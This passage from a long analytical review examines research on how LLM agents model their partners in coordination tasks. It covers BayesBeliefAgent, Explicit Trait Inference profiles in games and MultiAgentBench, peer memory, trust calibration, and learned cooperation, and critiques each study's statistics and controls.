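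Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to coordination. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use first messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then told the one it could reach something irrelevant. In others, agents told a partner where an object should go only after the partner had put it somewhere else, or asked a partner to act in a room the partner couldn't enter.

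Similar failures in deployed systems may have different causes. *ToMAS* (2026), a set of tests based on recorded failures of multi-agent systems, warns that some of these failures come from faulty communication rules, tools or system design. A better understanding of the partner would not fix those.

### BayesBeliefAgent

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap for cases where a partner changes what it is doing and the agent carries on with a plan that no longer fits. They used Burrito, an extension of Overcooked in which two cooks prepare meat or mushrooms, boil rice, wash plates and assemble burritos. A language model chooses a skill, such as chopping meat, and ordinary code carries it out in up to 30 steps.

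ProAgent, an earlier agent, also predicts what its teammate intends and has a language model plan around that prediction. But it calls the model only when its current skill finishes, becomes impossible or runs out of time, so it can keep chopping meat long after its partner has started doing the same.

BayesBeliefAgent watches its partner at every step and can interrupt itself:

1. It starts with a prior probability for each skill the partner might be using. This is the number of times the partner seems to have completed that skill so far, plus one, divided by the total of these figures for all skills.
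2. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as the partner acts. Since it can't see how the partner makes decisions, it takes the likelihood of each action under a skill from its own code for that skill.
3. Before including the newest action in this update, it checks how well the skill it had favoured so far explains what the partner has just done. If the probability of the recent actions under that skill is below 0.04, it registers a contradiction.
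4. If several further conditions hold, it drops its current skill and asks the language model for a new one. The prompt includes the updated probabilities.

The prior records the partner's habits, which Wang and colleagues' Bayesian delegation did not do. If the agent sorts skills into six groups, and the partner has washed plates four times and prepared rice once, the prior probability is 5/11 (45%) for washing plates, 18% for preparing rice, and 9% for each of the other four groups. Most of the estimate still concerns what the partner is doing now, so it describes a temporary state more than a trait.

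The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. Suppose the partner stops preparing rice and reaches for the meat. If the agent updated its estimate first, the estimate might immediately shift to "preparing meat", which explains the new action, and the agent would detect nothing surprising. By testing the old estimate first, the agent can detect that the assumption behind its current plan has failed.

The test alone would raise many false alarms. The agent multiplies probabilities over up to ten steps, and ten actions with a probability of 0.7 each already come to less than 0.03. It therefore interrupts itself only if all of these are true as well:

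- The favoured skill has stayed the same for three updates.
- Its probability was at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- It has not interrupted itself in the last six steps.

### What BayesBeliefAgent achieved

Goel and colleagues trained 12 partners to favour or avoid particular jobs, then paired the agent with them. Four partners differed in plating and washing (logistics), four in chopping and boiling rice (cooking), and four in fetching ingredients (sourcing). The main measure is the belief-action gap, the share of decisions in which an agent judges its partner correctly but acts as if it had not. Each cell below gives the result for BayesBeliefAgent first, then the result for ProAgent.

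| Measure | Open kitchen | Ring kitchen | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's skill identified correctly | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Suitable skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.26 |
| Doing the same job as the partner | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

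Both agents estimated what their partners were doing equally accurately, but in the open kitchen BayesBeliefAgent failed to act on its estimates half as often as the comparison agent. The comparison agent may not be ProAgent, though. The caption of the paper's detailed table describes it as a version of BayesBeliefAgent that cannot interrupt itself, and the differences in the gap exactly match those reported for that version. If so, both agents use the same estimator, which would explain their equal accuracy, and the comparison would isolate the effect of interruption more cleanly.

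The gap also depends on which actions count as suitable. The researchers decided this in advance by listing jobs that complement each other, and the same list applied whatever the state of the kitchen. By that list, an agent that delivers a finished burrito while its partner prepares meat has made a mistake, even though deliveries earn points. The paper also defines the gap both as a share of all decisions and as a share of the decisions in which the estimate was correct.

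Goel and colleagues compared the estimate's two uses by running versions that used it only to trigger interruptions, only as context in the prompt, or not at all. The table gives average rewards for these versions, ProAgent, and two agents trained with reinforcement learning, GAMMA and TALENTS. GAMMA practised with a wide range of generated partners. TALENTS learned a set of typical partner strategies and identifies which one its partner is using as they play.

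| Kitchen and partners | Trigger and context | Trigger only | Context only | Neither | ProAgent | TALENTS | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 | 1,405 | 1,190 | 1,080 | 732 | 1,212 | 1,189 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 305 | 263 | 274 | 388 | 398 | 360 |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 | 1,325 | 1,110 | 1,015 | 549 | 1,101 | 692 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 610 | 566 | 212 | 313 | 1,019 | 1,124 |
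| Ring, cooking | 231 | 225 | 264 | 215 | 161 | 935 | 649 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 | 475 | 439 | 607 | 271 | 1,237 | 864 |

The trigger alone did better than the context alone in five of these six settings, but results varied widely from run to run. The standard deviations for the four versions range from 152 to 582, and the version without any estimate, which appears to do best in the last row, has the highest. The full agent earned a clearly higher reward than the context-only version only in the open kitchen with logistics partners (by 343 points, with a 95% interval from 75 to 601) and with sourcing partners (by 310, from 42 to 566). The evidence for a smaller belief-action gap is stronger, with clear reductions in five of seven comparisons.

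Much of BayesBeliefAgent's lead over ProAgent does not come from modelling the partner. With logistics partners in the open kitchen, the full version scored 801 points more than ProAgent, and the version without any estimate of the partner scored 348 more. With sourcing partners, the version without an estimate achieved over half of the full version's lead. BayesBeliefAgent's prompt contains instructions that ProAgent's does not, and these might explain this part of the lead.

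The agent interrupted itself rarely, only twice per episode with logistics partners in the open kitchen. Goel and colleagues compared this with three other triggers:

- Interrupting every ten steps led to 43 interruptions per episode and a reward of 1,490.
- Interrupting when the partner finished a skill or picked up a relevant item led to 169 interruptions and a reward of 1,510.
- Asking another language model whether to interrupt led to 119 interruptions and a reward of 1,480.

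Rewards were therefore about the same, and the contradiction test's advantage was needing fewer calls to the language model. One exception was the open kitchen with cooking partners, where interrupting on a timer earned 515, compared with 337 for BayesBeliefAgent.

The interruptions seem too few to have had such large effects. An episode lasts 2,400 steps and a skill at most 30, so the agent chooses a skill at least 80 times. Two interruptions directly change only a small fraction of those choices, yet the reported gap with logistics partners fell from 0.43 to 0.17. Either each interruption had lasting effects on how the two cooks divided the work, or the measure covers only a small selection of decisions.

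Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 didn't help much. It raised the reward in three of the six open and ring settings and lowered it in the other three. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass things to each other, BayesBeliefAgent never averaged more than 45 points with either model.

In the ring kitchen and in Forced Coordination, the better of the two agents trained with reinforcement learning beat BayesBeliefAgent with every group of partners, often by a wide margin. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the language model's planning, which interruptions can't fix. The result is not evidence against modelling partners, since TALENTS also infers what kind of partner it has. Its advantage was training in these kitchens, which the language model lacked.

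## Written trait profiles put to the test

BayesBeliefAgent stored its estimate as a set of probabilities, mostly about what its partner was doing at that moment. In Explicit Trait Inference (ETI), a method from Abdurahman and colleagues, agents instead write a description of what each partner is generally like and reread it before every decision. The ETI experiments are probably the most direct test so far of whether written trait profiles help language-model agents work together.

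### How the method works

ETI requires no training, only some additional prompting:

1. After each round of interaction, a language model receives a description of the task, a record of what everyone did and what resulted, and the definitions of eight traits.
2. It rates each partner from 1 to 7 on every trait and gives two or three sentences of evidence for each rating.
3. When the agent next plans, acts or sends a message, the harness adds the latest profiles to its prompt, along with an instruction to use them to decide and coordinate better.

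| Dimension | Trait | What the model rates |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Execution ability | Whether the partner's chosen actions succeed, wise or not |
| Competence | Reliability | How consistent its performance and strategy are |
| Competence | Adaptability | Whether it changes its approach after failures or changes around it |
| Competence | Efficiency | How little effort it wastes |
| Warmth | Goal alignment | Whether it attempts things that serve the shared goal, successfully or not |
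| Warmth | Collaboration | Whether it tries to coordinate and support mutual benefit |
| Warmth | Trustworthiness | Whether it keeps commitments and avoids deception |
| Warmth | Maliciousness | Whether it sabotages others beyond what self-interest explains |

The prompt asks for stable patterns rather than isolated events. It gives no rules for responding to a low rating, so the agent has to work out its own response.

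Abdurahman and colleagues print one profile from the Stag Hunt in full. The partner was a script that hunted hare in about 85% of rounds and succeeded in about 85% of its attempts.

| Trait | Rating | Evidence, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Execution ability | 5 | Almost always succeeds when it hunts hare |
| Reliability | 3 | Occasional failures |
| Adaptability | 2 | Keeps choosing hare after failures to coordinate on stag |
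| Efficiency | 6 | Gets a steady payoff with little risk or effort |
| Goal alignment | 2 | Seldom tries for stag |
| Collaboration | 1 | No sign of coordinating on stag |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | Consistent, with no deception |
| Maliciousness | 1 | Acts from self-interest, not to cause harm |

The profile is right that this partner won't help catch a stag, which is what matters most for the next move. It also distinguishes an unhelpful partner from a hostile one, which a single warmth score would not do.

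Some of the profile's detail is less reliable. Two probabilities determined everything the script did, so there was little for eight ratings to describe. Execution ability and reliability both rest largely on the same success rate, but the first is rated 5 and the second 3. The evidence for self-interest is also weak, because a cautious hunter that doubted its partner would choose hare just as often. An agent that used this profile in another game might treat a cautious partner as a selfish one.

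### Results in the two games

The agent in every game was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers. It played 50 rounds against each scripted partner, and the researchers repeated every combination 25 times. Half the partners were noisy, with traits of 0.15 or 0.85. The baseline was the chain-of-thought agent, which saw the same history but wrote no profile.

Every round, the researchers also asked the agent whether its partner was cooperative and whether the partner was competent. The table gives the F1 scores for the agent's answers, first for the baseline and then for ETI. For warmth, F1 combines the share of cooperative partners that the agent recognised with the share of its "cooperative" answers that were right. A perfect score is 1.

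| Game and trait | All partners | Noisy partners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, competence | 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.71 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, warmth | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.02 / 0.49 |
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Stag Hunt, warmth | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.34 / 0.80 |

ETI improved almost every score, often by a lot. Half of the partners were cooperative, so on the usual definition of F1, an agent that always answered "cooperative" would score 0.67 and one that never did would score 0. The baseline's F1 of 0.02 therefore means that it hardly ever recognised a noisy cooperative partner, not that it was wrong 98% of the time. ETI's 0.49 is far better, but still below the 0.67 that an agent would get by always answering "cooperative".

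The agents' choices improved too. The F1 score for choosing the best action rose from 0.20 to 0.75 in the Stag Hunt and from 0.71 to 0.82 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. ETI also reduced the shortfall from the best possible total payoff, from 65% to 15% in the Stag Hunt and from 135% to 78% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shortfall can exceed 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the agent's payoffs there are never positive, so 135% means losing 2.35 times as much as necessary. These are cuts of 77% and 42%, although Abdurahman and colleagues report the smaller one as 45% in their abstract.

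These figures can be compared with what an agent would have earned against the same eight partners by always making the same choice. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that always hunted hare would have fallen 13% short of the best possible payoff when averaging the percentages for each partner, or 22% when comparing total payoffs. ETI, at 15%, therefore did about as well as a rule that ignores the partner. An agent that always hunted stag would have fallen short by 66% or 51% by the same two measures, which is close to the baseline's result. The profiles may mainly have stopped Qwen from hunting stag with partners that wouldn't or couldn't help.

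The Prisoner's Dilemma result is more impressive, despite the smaller reduction. An agent that always stayed silent would have deviated from the optimum by 167% in total, and one that always testified by 178%. For the noisy partners alone, the figures are 104% and 113%. ETI's 78% is lower than all of these, so the agents must have adapted to individual partners to some extent.

### Reusing a profile

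If a profile describes lasting traits, it should still be useful in a new game. Abdurahman and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test, an agent played 25 rounds, wrote a profile and then began a new game against a partner with the same traits. It kept the profile but couldn't update it or see the record of the earlier rounds. In the other test, the agent took the profile from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the reverse. The table gives F1 scores for judging the partner in the second game.

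| Second game and trait | No profile | Profile from the same game | Profile from the other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, warmth | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Stag Hunt, warmth | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Frozen profiles worked about as well as profiles that the agent kept updating, and better in the early rounds, when an agent starting without a profile had seen little. Updated profiles often needed around 25 rounds to settle. Profiles transferred well from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma but less well in the other direction, where the agent judged competence slightly less accurately than it did without a profile.

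The frozen profiles also help explain why ETI works. An agent with a frozen profile writes nothing new about its partner during the second game, so its advantage can't come from extra reasoning in each round. But it starts with information from 25 rounds that the baseline didn't have. A baseline given the record of those rounds, or just a count of the partner's choices and failures, might have done equally well.

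Transfer was also easier here than it would be with real agents. Each script had the same probability of cooperating in both games, whereas a real partner might hunt stag but defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the scripts reacted to the agent's behaviour either, so a frozen profile could not become outdated. When the researchers changed a partner's traits halfway through a game, ETI's emphasis on long-term patterns slowed the agent's adjustment.

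### MultiAgentBench

The games give each agent two actions and one partner. To test something closer to real work, Abdurahman and colleagues used four of the six scenarios in *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for teams of language-model agents. The four include the coding, research and bargaining scenarios that Keluskar and colleagues also used. Abdurahman's team ran the coding scenario both as a "graph", where the agents deal with each other directly, and as a "tree", where a central planner assigns the work.

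The fourth scenario is a nine-player game of Werewolf. A few players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate villagers, and all the players vote to eliminate a suspect each round. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, can learn one player's true side each round.

Each scenario has a task score, based on measures such as milestones reached, games won or the quality of the final product. There is also a coordination score, which in most scenarios averages a language model's marks for planning and communication.

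The agents ran on Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o-mini, with 100 runs per condition. The researchers also had each model write the profiles for the other model's agents. The baseline agents already had reasoning instructions suited to each task. The next table gives task scores without profiles and with profiles written by GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-8B.

| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini agents | Qwen agents |
|---|---|---|
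| Werewolf | 25.3 / 29.5 / 36.5 | 43.3 / 50.0 / 55.8 |
| Bargaining | 57.2 / 57.0 / 58.8 | 59.1 / 55.7 / 60.5 |
| Coding, graph | 51.2 / 53.3 / 52.8 | 57.4 / 56.4 / 56.8 |
| Coding, tree | 45.8 / 50.7 / 50.2 | 45.8 / 52.1 / 53.0 |
| Research | 69.8 / 68.3 / 70.3 | 62.8 / 76.0 / 70.0 |

The table compares scores with and without profiles in 20 cases. The researchers mark 11 as significant improvements. Of the other nine, four scores are higher with profiles and five are lower. The abstract's range of 3–29% covers only the gains. Profiles helped most consistently in Werewolf and in coding with a central planner. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that ETI is most useful where agents can reassign work, choose partners or identify opponents.

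Some of the Werewolf results are less certain than they look. When Qwen agents used their own profiles, the villagers' share of wins rose from 54% to 64%, which the researchers mark as significant. But in a standard test for two proportions, a difference at least this large between two sets of 100 games would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence is weaker still for the rise from 54% to 60% when Qwen agents used GPT-written profiles, and for the rise from 26% to 32% when GPT agents used their own. Only the rise from 26% to 44%, for GPT agents with Qwen-written profiles, is large enough to be convincing by itself.

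Bargaining scores changed by less than four points in either direction, although partners' traits matter a great deal in bargaining. When Keluskar and colleagues instructed GPT-4o agents to be highly agreeable in the same scenario, the share of bargains the agents concluded rose from 37% to 71%. A buyer can learn from a written profile that the seller is stubborn, but the profile doesn't make the seller more willing to concede.

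### Coordination scores and extra conversation

Coordination scores rose more than task scores did. The columns follow the same order as before.

| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini agents | Qwen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 54.3 / 55.6 / 57.6 | 60.2 / 59.5 / 65.2 |
| Bargaining | 77.5 / 70.1 / 69.7 | 75.0 / 88.8 / 79.4 |
| Coding, graph | 57.0 / 73.5 / 74.4 | 74.3 / 84.4 / 86.5 |
| Coding, tree | 52.2 / 73.0 / 74.4 | 60.4 / 66.8 / 66.3 |
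| Research | 56.4 / 73.2 / 69.8 | 70.6 / 77.1 / 78.4 |

Fifteen of these 20 comparisons are significant improvements. The clear exception is bargaining between GPT agents, where coordination fell by more than seven points whichever model wrote the profiles. Abdurahman and colleagues nevertheless describe coordination as improving in all settings. Their tables mark only significant improvements, so readers can't tell whether this loss was significant.

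A team can score higher on coordination and still do worse at its task. When Zhu and colleagues tested five models on coding, the ranking by coordination score was the exact reverse of the ranking by task score. In a building task in the video game Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five, 75, and the lowest task score, 0.21. ETI produced a similar split in the graph version of coding, where the coordination score of Qwen agents rose by 12 points with their own profiles while a separate measure of milestones fell from 52.3 to 48.7.

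The scoring rules also reward agents for talking at all, because a team that exchanges no messages gets zero for communication. In the research scenario, GPT agents started an average of 0.52 conversations without profiles and 1.75 with their own profiles. Their planning score barely changed, from 97.6 to 99.6, but their communication score rose from 15.1 to 46.8, which accounts for nearly all of the 17-point gain in coordination. At least some of the rise in communication probably came from fewer teams staying silent. An instruction to consult teammates more often might have had much the same effect.

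These conversations accounted for much of the token use (a token is a word or part of a word). When Qwen agents had their own profiles, token use per run rose from 62,000 to 131,000 in the graph version of coding, and from 66,000 to 121,000 in research. The cost was small, at most about 13 cents per run at the prices the researchers used. The larger problem is that the baseline agents had about half as much text in which to discuss the task and find mistakes.

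GPT-4o gave these scores. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* accompanying their paper that they used no human annotators, so no people checked whether GPT-4o favoured plans that mention teammates' strengths and weaknesses. Profiles would encourage such mentions even if the plans were no better.

### Who writes the profile

The researchers varied which model wrote the profiles, GPT or Qwen, to test whether the content mattered. If any extra text about partners were enough, both models' profiles should work equally well.

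In research and bargaining, Qwen used the whole rating scale in its profiles, while GPT-4o-mini gave mostly mild praise. Abdurahman and colleagues show both models' ratings of the same bargaining agent, which had asked for $11.26 twice and never adjusted its price.

| Trait | Qwen's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Execution ability | 4 | 5 |
| Reliability | 5 | 6 |
| Adaptability | 2 | 4 |
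| Efficiency | 4 | 5 |
| Goal alignment | 4 | 5 |
| Collaboration | 2 | 4 |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | 6 |
| Maliciousness | 1 | 1 |

This is a positivity bias. GPT's low ratings rise most, so a weak partner looks much like a good one, and an agent can't correct the ratings by subtracting the same amount from each. GPT-4o-mini also recognised the agent's rigidity but gave it a middling 4 for adaptability, whereas Qwen gave it a 2.

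The bias largely disappeared in coding, where error messages left less room for generous ratings. In one coding profile, an agent that kept producing syntax errors scored 1 on all four competence traits but 4 on goal alignment. The next plan assigned it no work, whereas a plan from a run without profiles assigned the same agent to write the first version of the program.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) suggests that agents' ratings of each other can also depend on things unrelated to the partner's conduct. In that study, language-model agents scored their own and one another's answers. Most rated their own answers higher than their peers rated them, and showing the models' names raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. The agent whose answer always appeared first scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random and the names were hidden. Abdurahman and colleagues did not test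 whether names or order affected their profiles.

Results from Werewolf support the idea that informative profiles matter. GPT agents scored 29.5 with their own profiles and 36.5 with profiles written by Qwen. But Qwen was also much better at Werewolf, scoring 43.3 without any profiles compared with GPT's 25.3. Qwen's profiles therefore gave GPT agents a stronger player's judgement of the game, and a short list of likely werewolves from Qwen might have helped them as much.

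In the research tasks, bland profiles sometimes worked as well as sharp ones, which is hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that only diverse and informative profiles bring improvements. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were bland, and it sometimes suspected malice although no agent had any reason to sabotage the work. Yet Qwen agents achieved their best research score, 76.0, with GPT-4o-mini's profiles and scored only 70.0 with their own. These profiles also produced large gains in coordination in both coding and research.

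### Ratings and votes in Werewolf

Werewolf assigns each player to a side, so the researchers could check the profiles against the players' true roles. On the seven-point scale, villagers scored on average 0.75 points higher than werewolves for trustworthiness and 0.73 points lower for maliciousness. The model that wrote the profiles had to infer these differences from the players' behaviour. The gaps are modest, but the one for trustworthiness was larger in games that the villagers won.

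The ratings also predicted the votes. Players rated as highly malicious were more likely to be voted out, and those rated as highly trustworthy were less likely to be, especially if they also seemed capable. A statistical model using the ratings distinguished eliminated players from survivors with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen eliminated player above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings were much less useful for predicting the choices of the Witch, a villager who can poison one player and protect another. The AUC was 0.61 for whom she poisoned and 0.57 for whom she protected.

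Although the ratings predict the votes, they may not cause them. The players' conversation shapes both, so an agent that found someone suspicious might have rated that player as malicious and voted against them without reading the rating. In a transcript the researchers quote, an agent cites Ethel's high maliciousness rating as a reason to suspect her, but it also suspects Marguerite, whose rating is low, because her questions might hide something. A more direct test would be to alter some of the ratings before a vote and check whether the votes change.

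### The missing controls

Three simple comparisons would show what a written profile adds. In the first, an agent gets the same number of tokens to think and talk with but writes no profile. In the second, the agent is told to coordinate better but has no profile. In the third, it gets each partner's profile under another partner's name, which keeps the amount and style of the text the same but makes the information wrong. *MultiAgentBench* would allow all three, but Abdurahman and colleagues tried none of them. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) makes a related comparison in a simulated physical task, varying what agents can see of a partner independently of whether they predict its next action.

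In the two games, the obvious alternative to a written profile is a program that counts how often its partner cooperates and how often the partner's actions succeed, then labels each trait high if the count is more than half the rounds. If the true rates are 0.15 or 0.85, the program will be right about a given trait 97% of the time, and about both traits 95% of the time, after only five rounds. Qwen found this difficult even with a profile, but a few lines of code could have put the counts in its prompt. ETI's advantage over chain-of-thought reasoning therefore shows that the model needed help summarising a long history, but it doesn't show that the model needed eight psychological traits.

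In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with some of these controls, but used numerical records instead of written profiles. Six agents answered questions together, and each could read one short passage. Two of them always held the relevant passages, but nobody knew which two. In each of three rounds, every agent read one agent's answer and revised its own. A program chose whose answer each agent would read and learned from the accuracy of the revised answers.

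After 40 questions, the researchers gave the team 40 new ones. The program kept its records, started over, or kept the records but with the peers' identities shuffled. They repeated this 12 times with each of two models.

| Effect of keeping the records rather than starting afresh | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting another agent that held a relevant passage | +4.9 percentage points | +4.1 percentage points |
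| Accuracy of final answers | −1.3 points (−3.2 to +0.6) | +0.2 points (−0.6 to +1.0) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The records led agents to better-informed peers, but the answers did not measurably improve. Finding the right peer may have helped so little because the questions were built around two passages held by different agents, and agents could share only their answers, not their passages. For Qwen, shuffling the records removed the improvement in the program's choices, so that improvement depended on having the right record for each peer.

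Chu and colleagues also compared their program, which considers nine features of each possible choice, with one that tracks only how often it has chosen a peer and the average result. On the first 40 questions, the tally led to more accurate answers with Gemma and more exact matches to the correct answer with Qwen. This shows that a richer model of a partner can do worse than a simple one, and that choosing better partners doesn't guarantee better work. The comparison didn't test ETI, whose profiles can record things a tally can't, such as whether a partner failed through bad luck or bad faith.

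### Stronger models

The main ETI experiments used two small, older models. Abdurahman and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In Werewolf, o3's villagers won 99% of games without profiles, which left almost no room for improvement, and 97% with them. Their coordination score rose from 82.1 without profiles to 84.9 with them.

In the graph version of the coding scenario, o3's task score rose slightly, from 51.4 to 52.4, and its average number of milestones rose from 16.5 to 17.9, but its coordination score fell from 85.2 to 81.3. Qwen agents showed the reverse pattern in the same scenario, coordinating better but reaching fewer milestones. The researchers conclude that ETI still helps larger models, mainly with coordination, but o3's coding result contradicts the claim about coordination.

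No independent team seems to have repeated the ETI experiments on 2026 models. The closest evidence is from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), which tested how well seven recent models use evidence about an unreliable partner. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check the result, help the partner or take over. The rules and costs were explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. The models received the interaction history but did not write a profile.

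GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models managed between 56.5% and 81.5%:

| Model | All three decisions optimal |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

Many of the mistakes were in how the models acted on the evidence. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a partner on its standard contract after a success and switch to a performance-based contract after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they bought too much in both cases. In 32 scenarios where testing the partner's work first was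 not worth the cost, Gemini paid for a test in 26 and Sonnet in 29.

For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have assigned to the partner's possible states. This corrected some mistakes but introduced new ones. An ETI profile is a much rougher estimate, so a model that misuses exact probabilities may well misuse a profile too. But the scenarios stated how the partners worked, which left less to infer than in a long coding project where an agent can rely only on its teammates' past behaviour.

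## Whether agents coordinate as well without an explicit model

A profile that a model writes from a partner's history can't contain more information about the partner than the history does. An agent that already has the full history and uses it perfectly would gain nothing from the profile. Real agents fall short of this, so an explicit model (a description of the partner that an agent produces as a separate step) may still help them. The argument that it does has three premises:

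1. The model that chooses the actions doesn't already extract what matters from the history.
2. A short description keeps what matters.
3. Writing and reading the description earns more than other uses of the same computation.

If the first premise is false, an implicit model is enough, so the agent can adapt to its partner from the history without describing the partner. A description could still help if the history is missing or too long for the agent's input, or if people want to check what the agent assumes.

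### Whether the acting model already uses the history

GPT-4's trouble with turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes supports the first premise. Akata and colleagues had it play ten rounds in which two players each chose football or ballet. If both chose football, GPT-4 got 10 points and its partner 7. Ballet reversed those scores, and different choices earned both players nothing. When its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose football every time, so they matched in half the rounds. It did the same when the researchers changed the labels, payoffs and cover story.

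GPT-4 could predict the program's moves, though. When the researchers asked it for the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. They then had GPT-4 predict the program's move before choosing its own, and it began taking turns in round 5. The table shows how often the two players matched.

| GPT-4's partner | Without prediction | With prediction |
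|---|---|---|
| Program that takes turns | 50% | 80% |
| Program that always chooses ballet | 60% | 90% |
| Another GPT-4 with the same prompt | 60% | 100% |

Each figure seems to come from a single ten-round game, so a few moves account for each difference. The benefit of prediction also depended on which role GPT-4 played. When the turn-taking program was the player that preferred football, prediction lowered the match rate from 50% to 30%.

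A larger experiment with 195 people is more convincing. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with either the ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the predicting version and scored 0.74 higher on average (95% interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cooperated slightly more often, but the difference in people's scores was only 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51).

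The ordinary version answered immediately, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer rather than from thinking about the partner. Knowing more about a partner also doesn't always lead to cooperation. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It started cooperating again when they told it the other player sometimes made mistakes.

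### Learning to infer partners without describing them

With suitable training, an agent can learn to use the history of play directly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). In their version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

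Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple players with random strategies. Each simple player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks saw the history of the game but no label identifying their opponent, so they had to infer who it was from the moves.

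One training method adjusted the network directly towards higher rewards. The other trained it to predict how games continue, including the partner's moves, and then chose actions by simulating the next 15 rounds. Neither method included a hand-built model or written description of the partner. With both, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues explain this by training the networks in separate stages:

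1. A network that trained only against simple players learned to recognise each one's habits and play the best reply within the same game.
2. The researchers froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, by making cooperation worthwhile for the frozen network while keeping most of the benefit.
3. They then trained two extorting networks against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate, and they moved towards mutual cooperation.

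Suppose an extorting player cooperates after 70% of its partner's cooperative moves and never after a defection. The partner gives up 1 point with each cooperative move and gets back 1.4 on average, so a partner that adapts will keep cooperating. The partner then earns 0.4 points per round, while the extorting player earns 1.3. If both players use this kind of pressure and adapt to it, defecting lowers each player's score.

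Removing either of two parts of the training led to mutual defection. In one test, the networks trained without the simple players, so they had no variety of habits to learn from. In the other, the researchers told each network at the start of a game which simple player it faced, or that it faced another learner. A network with this information doesn't need to adapt during the game, and a partner that doesn't adapt can't be extorted into cooperating.

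The networks that failed to cooperate had accurate descriptions of their partners throughout training, which changed what they learned. A language-model agent that receives a profile after training doesn't lose its ability to adapt. The result therefore shows that agents can learn to cooperate without an explicit model, but not that adding one to an existing agent does harm.

The networks trained by prediction learned from about 800,000 games. With the other method, some pairs in the third stage went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could develop the same ability because they also learn from varied material, but they tested only small networks in one game.

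### What a short description can lose

Suppose an agent notes that its turn-taking partner in the Battle of the Sexes "chooses ballet half the time". The note is accurate, but an agent relying on it does best by choosing football every time, which averages 5 points per round. If the agent instead notes that the partner "alternates between football and ballet", it can match every move and average 8.5. Without the prediction step, GPT-4 played as if it had only the first note.

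Some partners need a more detailed description than others. Two counts are enough for the scripts in the ETI experiments, but the simple players that Weis and colleagues used need five probabilities. A single rating for cooperativeness would leave out too much. If an agent cooperates in half its rounds, tit-for-tat and a player that tosses a coin will both cooperate about half the time and would get about the same rating, but the agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against the coin-tosser.

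The second premise is therefore most likely to hold when partners have steady habits and the agent records the pattern that matters for its choice. Frozen ETI profiles worked well under these conditions, but ETI was slow to adjust when a partner's traits changed. ETI normally keeps the history in the prompt alongside the profile, so information the profile omits is still available. However, the acting model then has to identify what the profile missed, which it cannot do if the first premise is true.

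### Seeing, sharing and predicting in household tasks

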